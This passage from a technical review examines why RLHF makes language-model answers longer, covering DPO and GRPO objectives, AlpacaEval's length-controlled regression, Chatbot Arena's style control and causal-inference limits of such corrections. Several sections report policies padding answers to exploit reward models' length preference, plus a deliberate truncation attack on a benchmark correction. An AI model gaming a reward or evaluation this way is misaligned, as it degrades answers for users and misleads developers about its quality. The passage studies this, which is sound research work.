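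Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has the most influence on what the reward model learns. The regressional explanation is simpler. A reward model that measures content poorly will give its largest score gaps to pairs that differ greatly in length, because length is the feature it detects most reliably. Either way, its worst errors occur when a good short answer is compared with a poor long one, the comparison that matters most for discouraging padding.

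### A rival explanation: the training objective

The formula that turns rewards or preferences into changes to the policy could also lengthen answers, even if the reward didn't depend on length. That wouldn't be a Goodhart failure, because the policy wouldn't be exploiting a proxy, and a better reward model wouldn't fix it.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, make this argument about DPO. They compare how strongly the DPO loss responds to a change in the probability of the chosen answer and of the rejected one:

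response to chosen / response to rejected = π(rejected) / π(chosen).

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each extra token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make an answer about 1,000 times less probable. When the chosen answer is longer, the loss is therefore most sensitive to that answer, and training makes it more probable. When the rejected answer is longer, training mostly makes the rejected answer less probable, which doesn't necessarily make short answers more probable.

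The argument has a gap because training adjusts the policy's parameters, which affect the loss through the logarithms of these probabilities. Equal changes in either answer's log-probability have equally large effects on the loss, so the imbalance in the formula disappears. Length can still matter because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and longer answers have more terms. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) gives a different reason. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the DPO loss was larger when the chosen answer was longer, so those pairs had more influence on training.

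The proposed remedy, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one. It replaces the probability p of each extra token with p^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with α = 0 the extra tokens don't count.

Liu, Bai and colleagues tested both methods on six Llama and Qwen models. On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, DPO lengthened answers by 8% to 41%, while LD-DPO left them slightly shorter than before training and scored better. But on another benchmark, MT-Bench, DPO shortened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers from 359 tokens to 321.

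LD-DPO's success doesn't show that the objective caused the length bias, because ignoring extra tokens also weakens any preference for length in the labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, using DPO with two sets of labels, one from GPT-4o and one that always favoured the larger model's answer. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, so the labels affected length under the same objective.

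*BA-DPO* (2026) used preferences from human annotators to test SamPO, a variant of DPO meant to stop an answer's token count from distorting its implicit reward. With models of two sizes, SamPO produced longer answers than ordinary DPO. It should have produced shorter ones if the token count were the main cause of the extra length.

### Dividing by length in GRPO

A similar dispute concerns GRPO, a reinforcement learning method widely used for reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

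advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division makes training discourage long wrong answers less than short ones, and favour short correct answers over long ones. For example, if two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the short answer but only 0.001 for the long one.

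Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions, by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew with both methods as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. So the divisions explained only some of the growth.

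*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that high accuracy pushes answers to become shorter and low accuracy pushes them to become longer. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where these two pressures roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a newer method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces the lengthening largely to wrong answers, since a related method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained only on right ones.

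Some developers have changed the formula. The version used to train *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, divides by the total number of tokens in a batch instead of by each answer's length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although it isn't part of PPO's formula. One of the five was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have affected the older results too.

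### Telling the two apart

The most direct test is to keep the training method fixed and change the reward. If the method is what makes answers longer, they should get longer no matter what the reward favours.

Singhal and colleagues had already done this, although they weren't testing for a flaw in TRL. With the balanced Stack data, PPO made answers shorter. They also trained a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to score shorter answers higher (a correlation of about −0.3). PPO against that model didn't lengthen answers. Dividing by length may have changed how much answers grew in their other runs, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the growth.

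The opposite test keeps the reward fixed and changes the training method, as the comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO did. Best-of-n is also useful, because if a reward model picks long answers from a set of samples, the preference must come from the reward model.

A policy that exploits a preference for length should gain reward as its answers grow, so growth that continues after the reward has stalled suggests another cause. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports this pattern in training that rewarded only correctness, where accuracy on a fixed set of easy questions levelled off while the answers to them kept getting longer.

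Longer output can also be a side effect of better reasoning. In training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a reward model that scored only the final answer, yet most of the added length was in the reasoning before it. NVIDIA distinguishes this added length from reward hacking. The reward model couldn't directly reward longer reasoning because it never scored that text, although longer reasoning may have led to answers that scored higher.

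### Measurements on newer models

Learned reward models can still cause large increases in length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts, its answers doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. Their version of the GRPO formula doesn't divide by answer length, so if their code follows the formula, that division can't explain the longer answers.

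The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It had penalised verbose mathematics solutions in Fein and colleagues' tests, but evidently it can lead a policy to write much longer answers to general prompts.

The higher score did not require the extra length. When Li and colleagues scaled rewards down for longer answers, the same model scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. With Llama-7B, by contrast, Singhal and colleagues found that changes to PPO that limited length always reduced the reward. A stronger policy probably has more ways to improve, and a more accurate reward model can detect those improvements. But ordinary training still made answers longer, perhaps because that was the easiest way to raise the score.

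*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found much less growth with the same reward model. Total output rose by 11% for Qwen3-4B, from 3,792 tokens to 4,207, and by 10% for GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model. These totals include the models' reasoning, so the final answers could have grown by much more than 11% without changing the total much.

Weng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with two other rewards. Output grew by 12% when a language model gave an overall score and by 9% when one graded answers against a checklist. The growth could be similar because all three rewards favour length about equally, or because longer reasoning helps with all of them. It could also come from the training method, since all three runs used GSPO, where the bias from dividing by length is thought to be stronger. Repeating the runs without that division would help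 to separate these explanations.

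## How length-controlled evaluation works

Because judges often favour longer answers, a higher win rate after training may come from better answers, longer ones or both. Length-controlled evaluation keeps the same answers and judge, but statistically adjusts the results to estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long.

### AlpacaEval before the correction

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

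The first version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length, because its developers had found that people showed similar biases on the data they analysed. But AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, and model developers could raise their models' scores by making answers longer in ways that would probably not have worked on human judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a correction.

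The corrected number is meant to behave like an ordinary win rate. It should stay between 0% and 100%, a model compared with itself should get 50%, and swapping the two models should turn a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would break these rules.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. A model affects the judge's verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. The correction is meant to keep only the direct effect.

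To do this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts

P(m beats b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula adds up three terms:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
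- In the length term, ΔL is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models.
- In the instruction term, γ_x is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty matters to this comparison. A baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

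The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The length term is 0.76φ for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96φ at two standard deviations, and 0.995φ at three. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns.

The formula also has the intended properties. If a model is compared with itself, all three terms are zero, so the prediction is 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, which turns a probability of p into 1 − p.

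### Fitting and correcting

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with a joint regression on all the models, setting ψ_m − ψ_b to 1. They then hold those difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients to each model's own 805 results. Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others.

To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

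corrected win rate = 100 × average of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ).

Suppose θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, φ = 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The model's predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Removing the length term lowers it to σ(−0.4), or 40%.

Because each model has its own φ, the estimate depends on how that model's results vary with length across instructions. If a model's answers are always far longer than the baseline's, by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. The method therefore works best for models whose answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter.

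### Effect on the scores

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates for four of the six models they tested. The first model is the baseline, so its standard win rate is 50% by definition.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
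|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt could move the baseline model's raw win rate across a range of 41 points. The correction reduced that range to about 10 points. For Mixtral, it removed almost all the variation.

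It worked less well for Claude 2.1, which still gained five points when asked for more detail, enough to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4 under its standard prompt. But some variation should remain even after a perfect correction, because asking for more or less detail can add or remove useful facts. These results don't show how much of the remaining variation comes from such changes in content.

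The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Among 38 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong.

Chatbot Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length, and its voters also favoured longer answers. Closer agreement with that ranking therefore can't show that the correction removed all length bias. More likely, the GPT-4 judge had rewarded length more than the voters did, and the correction removed some of the excess.

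On the leaderboard of March 2024, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's on average, rose 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. One of these models, a version of Mistral that used best-of-16 sampling, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, since their developers may have used the benchmark as a target.

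### Two simpler corrections

Other people had already proposed simpler corrections, and Dubois and colleagues compared two of them with the regression.

A length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the tested model wrote the longer answer and those where it wrote the shorter one, then averages the two groups' win rates with equal weight. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the two models' answers. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions, and an S-shaped one worked best.

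| Method | Variation across prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled (regression) | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The variation is the normalized standard deviation of the win rate across the concise, standard and verbose prompts. The regression did best on this measure and on agreement with Chatbot Arena, but length normalization came close and was harder to exploit by truncation. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result is easier to interpret. The regression estimates a direct effect, and its fitted coefficients also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard.

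### Cheating by cutting answers short

The last column of the table comes from a deliberate attack on the corrections. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most answers are useless. The regression without a safeguard raised it to 25.9%.

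Suppose, for example, that a developer truncates all but 50 of the 805 answers, and that the intact answers win 70% of the time while the truncated ones always lose. The raw win rate is about 4%. Since the truncated answers are all very short and the intact ones are close to the baseline's length, a regression would attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would win about 70% of the time at equal length.

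The length-balanced rate is even easier to exploit. If the 50 intact answers are all slightly longer than the baseline's, they form one of the two groups by themselves, and the average is (70% + 0%) / 2 = 35%. Length normalization is less vulnerable because it uses only the average difference in length, so it doesn't matter which answers the developer cuts.

To protect the regression, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty for large values of φ. The fit then attributes poor results to the model term first, and only the remainder to length. This reduced the truncated model's corrected win rate from 25.9% to 12.2%, with almost no effect on ordinary models. The penalty is a partial defence, because the corrected rate was still more than three times the raw one.

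Few developers would release a model that behaved like this, but a milder version could occur without any cheating. A model that declines difficult questions in a few words and answers the others at full length would also have its failures concentrated among its short answers, and the regression might give it too much credit.

### Stating the length in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) takes another approach. It argues that the right length for an answer is often undefined. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval instruction. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also serves as the baseline. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a language model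 judges it against the baseline as usual.

This avoids a statistical correction, but it mixes the quality of a model's answers with its ability to count words. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. Dividing each win rate by the share of answers within the limit shows that GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of the comparisons in which it complied, and Llama about 43%. The two models complied on different instructions, so this comparison is rough, but Llama's higher overall score seems to come from keeping to the limit.

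### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena introduced a correction for its own rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, called style control. The site already used a Bradley-Terry model, with a strength β for each chatbot instead of a score for each answer. Style control adds four features of the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

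The features z₁ to z₄ compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The regression estimates the weights γ and the strengths β together. Chatbots are then ranked by β, their estimated strength when both answers have the same style.

Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, and then normalized. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is 0.33.

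Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, then one standard deviation of extra length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, which raises an even chance to 56%. Zilinskas and colleagues found a smaller effect in the French votes, an 8.3% increase in odds, but their analysis also adjusted for vocabulary.

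Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so the coefficients depend on which features the regression includes. Leaving out length more than tripled the coefficient for lists, to 0.111, while leaving out formatting raised the coefficient for length only slightly, to 0.267.

The corrections changed the overall ranking considerably for some models, as these examples show.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
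|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Although length had the largest coefficient, correcting for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length did. A model's change in rank depends on how much voters care about a feature of style and on how unusual the model is in that feature. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first under every correction, but Grok-2 fell from a tie for second to fifth when the regression corrected for both length and formatting.

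Unlike the AlpacaEval regression, style control uses one length coefficient for all models. A developer who truncated one model's answers would barely change that coefficient, so the model could gain only a limited bonus for brevity. However, the correction is the same whether a model's extra length is useful explanation or padding. LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational and that a factor such as step-by-step reasoning might increase both length and quality, so the coefficient may not measure a causal effect.

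### Length corrections in current use

Later leaderboards adopted similar methods. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI's regression corrects for the difference in token count, the amount of formatting and the time each answer took to load.

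Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both tended to write long answers. Voters also preferred answers that loaded more slowly, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. But long answers usually take longer to load, so it is hard to tell how much length and loading time each influenced the votes.

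Chatbot Arena has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Arena (2026) reports that its main text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026. The company still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. In a release of its past rankings from 2026, Arena lists versions with and without style control for four leaderboards: text, images as input, web search and documents. Its leaderboards for web development and for generating images and video have only one version. Anyone who cites a chatbot's Arena rank therefore needs to say which version it comes from.

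The method has changed little, although LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended version that also counts emojis and classifies the emotional tone of each answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* analysed votes up to July 2025 and found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. LMArena has also published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, which includes an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard.

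A correction developed for ordinary chat may not suit other tasks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company made the uncorrected ranking the default for web search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study those effects first.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from some one-to-one chats that it turns into comparisons between two models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias, as it had done for length.

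## Which of the three failures length control removes

Length-controlled evaluation is most useful against the causal failure, because it reduces how much padding can raise a model's rank. It handles the regressional failure crudely, removing the real information about quality in length along with the noise. It is least reliable for the extremal failure, where a model's answers may be so long that there are few others of equal length to compare them with. In all three cases it changes only how people compare finished models, not the reward that produced the long answers.

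### Rankings and rewards

Weng and colleagues changed the training reward so that policies wrote shorter answers, then scored the policies on Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark whose built-in length correction adds relative length to a Bradley-Terry model. Their preferred training method beat its length-controlled rivals with or without this correction. Such a correction might lower the rank of a policy that had learned to pad, but the policy would go on padding.

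A corrected ranking can still influence training if developers use it to choose between models. Dubois and colleagues also suggest applying their correction to the reward in RLHF, but they did not try it.

Another option is to change the judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found a direction that tracks length in the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) of language models used as judges. Removing the component along that direction moved the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. Unlike a regression, this changes the verdicts themselves, so it would also change the reward if such a judge supplied one in training.

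### Credit for real information

If length is a noisy sign of quality, part of the extra score a long answer gets for its length is justified, but a length correction can't separate that part from the rest. In the extreme case, the toy reward model uses only length and gives every answer a score of R = 0.5L. Answers of equal length all get the same score, so a ranking corrected for length would contain no information, even though the uncorrected scores were right on average for ordinary answers.

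Scale AI's correction for loading time may cause a similar loss. Claude models respond more slowly with extended thinking. They also did better with it on difficult prompts, though not consistently on easy ones. When Scale AI corrected for loading time alone in the regression, Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell from second place to seventh. Some of that fall is justified if voters mistake a long wait for careful work. But if the extra time produced better answers, the correction also removed credit for that improvement.

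Length control also leaves in noise unrelated to length. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on the same leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large, although all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges can also favour jargon or vagueness. The model at the top of a corrected leaderboard has probably benefited from some of this noise, so its score will tend to overstate its quality.

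### What it means to hold length equal

Padding calls for a causal correction that removes only the effect of length on the judge. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who introduced style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, call length a confounder, which usually means a common cause of two other things. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, which seems more accurate because length depends on which model wrote the answer.

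Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines two ways of setting a mediator aside. The controlled direct effect is

CDE(z) = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)],

where Y is the outcome, x and x* are the two treatments, and z is the value at which someone holds the mediator in both cases. For answer length, x is the tested model, x* is the baseline, Y is how much the judge likes the answer, and z is a length imposed on both.

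The natural direct effect instead holds the mediator at the value it would have had under x*. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The controlled effect is the difference between treated and untreated patients when all of them take a prescribed dose of aspirin. For the natural effect, each patient takes the amount they would have taken without the drug. If the drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled effect at a suitable dose is not.

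Dubois and colleagues based their regression on methods for the controlled direct effect, with the difference in length held at zero. In terms of the answer's own length, though, the result looks more like a natural effect, because it gives the tested model the length that the baseline used for each instruction, just as a natural effect keeps each patient at their usual dose of aspirin.

The choice of length matters whenever brevity hurts some models more than others. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if the treatment and the mediator interact, the controlled direct effect differs from one level of the mediator to another. A model that argues well in 600 words might have to skip steps in 100, and so beat a rival at 600 words but lose to it at 100, which a single corrected win rate can't show.

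### Causes that nobody measured

Estimating such effects from ordinary data requires strong assumptions. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* lists four for natural effects. Two concern the treatment, and AlpacaEval largely meets them because every model answers the same 805 instructions. A third is that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. This assumption usually fails because nobody assigns the mediator at random. The fourth is that the treatment doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

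The content of an answer violates both of these assumptions. More content makes an answer longer and also makes the judge more likely to prefer it, and the amount of content depends on which model wrote the answer. The regression includes the difficulty of each instruction, but not the content of each answer.

Epidemiologists know this problem from the birthweight paradox. Smoking during pregnancy harms babies, yet among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) explain in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* that if a small baby's mother didn't smoke, something else must have made the baby small, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which are much more dangerous than smoking. Comparing babies of equal weight is therefore unfair to the non-smokers.

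Comparing answers of equal length can be unfair in the same way. Suppose a model that usually writes long answers gives one as short as the baseline's. That length is normal for the baseline, but something probably made the model's answer short, such as the model knowing little about the subject, and that would also make the answer worse.

### A worse model that ranks higher

The toy model shows how large the resulting error can be. Let Dc and Dp be a model's average differences from the baseline in content and padding, so that its average difference in length is DL = Dc + Dp. Suppose the judge values content fully and padding half as much:

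log-odds of winning = Dc + 0.5Dp.

If content and padding vary independently and by equal amounts from one instruction to the next, then on average half of any extra length is content, which adds 1 per unit to the log-odds, and half is padding, which adds 0.5. A straight-line fit therefore gives length a slope of 0.75. The correction subtracts 0.75 × DL from the original log-odds.

| | Dc | Dp | DL | Judge's log-odds | Corrected log-odds |
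|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 + 0.375 = 0.375 |

Model A's content advantage over the baseline is twice model B's. Before the length correction, A beats the baseline 82% of the time and B beats it 50% of the time. After the correction, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 59%, so B ranks higher despite its weaker content.

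Substituting DL = Dc + Dp shows why:

corrected log-odds = Dc + 0.5Dp − 0.75(Dc + Dp) = 0.25Dc − 0.25Dp.

After the correction, a unit of padding subtracts 0.25 from the reward instead of adding 0.5. This removes the incentive to pad, but the correction also cuts the credit for content by three-quarters.

The corrected figure for A accurately describes only those of A's answers that happen to be as long as the baseline's. Those answers contain 1 unit less content and 1 unit less padding than A's average, so they are no better than the baseline's. But a developer wants to know how A's usual answers would fare if someone cut them to the baseline's length without touching the content. Removing 2 units of padding gives Dc = 1 and Dp = −1, with log-odds of 0.5. Adding half a unit of padding to B's answers gives log-odds of 0.25, so A is correctly ranked ahead of B.

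The regression would give the same results with a slope of 0.5, the effect of padding on this judge. An experiment that padded answers at random could estimate that number. Observational data give 0.75 because they mix the effect of length with the effect of the content that usually comes with it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang say they hope to run randomized trials of length and formatting for a similar reason.

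The toy model probably exaggerates the problem. It assumes that half of all extra length is content, whereas Singhal and colleagues' data suggested at most about 16%, if the labels contained no errors. At 16%, the fitted slope would be 0.58, and the corrected log-odds would be 0.34 for A and 0.29 for B. That puts A narrowly ahead of B, which is the correct order. For these two models, the order reverses when content makes up more than a fifth of extra length.

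The real AlpacaEval regression is also nonlinear. Its length term flattens out, and it penalises large length coefficients. These features would change the numbers above and limit how much a model can lose, but they don't separate content from padding, so a reversal remains possible.

A correction can do harm when the judge has no length bias. Suppose the judge's log-odds equal Dc, with no weight on padding. Longer answers still win more often because they contain more, and the fitted slope is 0.5. The correction moves A from 1 to 0 and B from 0.5 to 0.75, reversing a correct ranking. Since some judges are close to neutral about length and others are not, *Judging the Judges* recommends testing each judge instead of assuming the direction of its bias.

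### When the lengths barely overlap

If a language model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proves that the farther a "what if" question lies from the data, the more its answer depends on the choice of statistical model. Two curves can fit the data equally well at the observed lengths but give very different scores at a length the language model never used.

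Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) provide a possible example in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five length ranges. The baseline answers came from the same model and averaged 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Average length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
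| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works as intended in the first four ranges, shrinking the spread from about 50 points to about 10. In the last range, the raw win rate falls by only 4 points but the corrected one falls by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent. That could explain the drop in the raw rate, but not why the correction subtracts roughly 0.7 in log-odds from answers of 600 to 800 words and 1.3 from the longest ones. The most likely reason is that very few of the longest answers were close in length to the baseline's, so the regression had little basis for separating length from quality.

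Even a reliable estimate at equal length would miss part of the extremal failure, because the excess length is itself what makes an overlong answer worse. In the version of the toy model with a length limit, quality is V = c − max(0, L − 3). Suppose a policy's answers average 3 units of content and 3 of padding, so L = 6 and their quality is about 0. Suppose also that every baseline answer is exactly average and that the judge's log-odds equal the true difference in quality. The judge then correctly rates the policy's answers about equal to the baseline's.

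Almost all the policy's answers are past the limit, and among them each extra unit of length goes with a loss of 0.5 in quality. A linear correction extends that slope back to the baseline's length:

0 − (−0.5 × 6) = 3.

Log-odds of 3 correspond to a win rate of 95%. The judge had penalised the answers for being too long, and the correction removed that penalty from the score, even though readers would still get the long answers.

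### Information and desirability

Hu and colleagues doubt that judges respond to length as such. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the question). On this account, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

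To test the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo produce several versions of its answers with roughly the same information mass, and compared these with its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than half of their comparisons, despite being three times as long. Versions that were biased, contradictory, illogical, abusive or full of unrelated detail also lost. Versions prompted to be relevant or logical won more than half. In a second experiment, they asked for concise or detailed answers without restricting anything else. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

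The triple-paste result is good evidence that this judge doesn't reward just any extra text. But triple-pasting is a very obvious kind of padding, unlike the polished elaboration that a policy might learn. The other prompts change several things at once, and entropy doesn't measure whether information is useful, since a paragraph of irrelevant but surprising facts would score highly on it.

Hu and colleagues also scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. The average scores were 1.2, 3.2 and 4.1, and the order was the same for all ten models. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but they also say the detailed answers contained more information, so some of the higher score may have been deserved. This is also the regressional objection to length control. If judges prefer longer answers because they contain more information, correcting for length removes credit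 for that information.

### Comparing answers of matched length

An alternative to regression is to compare only answers of similar length. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests whether reward models give consistent scores to reworded text, did this to check that its improved reward model wasn't winning through longer answers. Among pairs that differed by at most three tokens, the improved model's answers won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 such pairs, so sampling error is 3 to 5 points and the 52% could easily be chance. The pairs are also a selected group, so comparing them is unfair in the same way as comparing babies of equal birthweight.

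Hu and colleagues change the baseline instead. Their AdapAlpaca benchmark compares each answer with a reference from the same length range, using the five sets of answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote to the ranges above. This intervenes on the reference's length, so it doesn't depend on finding answers that happen to match. But it measures something different from the regression, because it holds length near the tested model's usual level, not the baseline's. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a word limit may also change the reference's quality.

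They used AdapAlpaca to study TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO, which lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%. On ordinary AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rates of the three model sizes by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. At matched length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when longer answers were compared with longer references, although the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because they use different references.

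### Human votes on the same answers

Hu and colleagues then asked 25 technology industry professionals and researchers to judge the same comparisons. The answers came from three models under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

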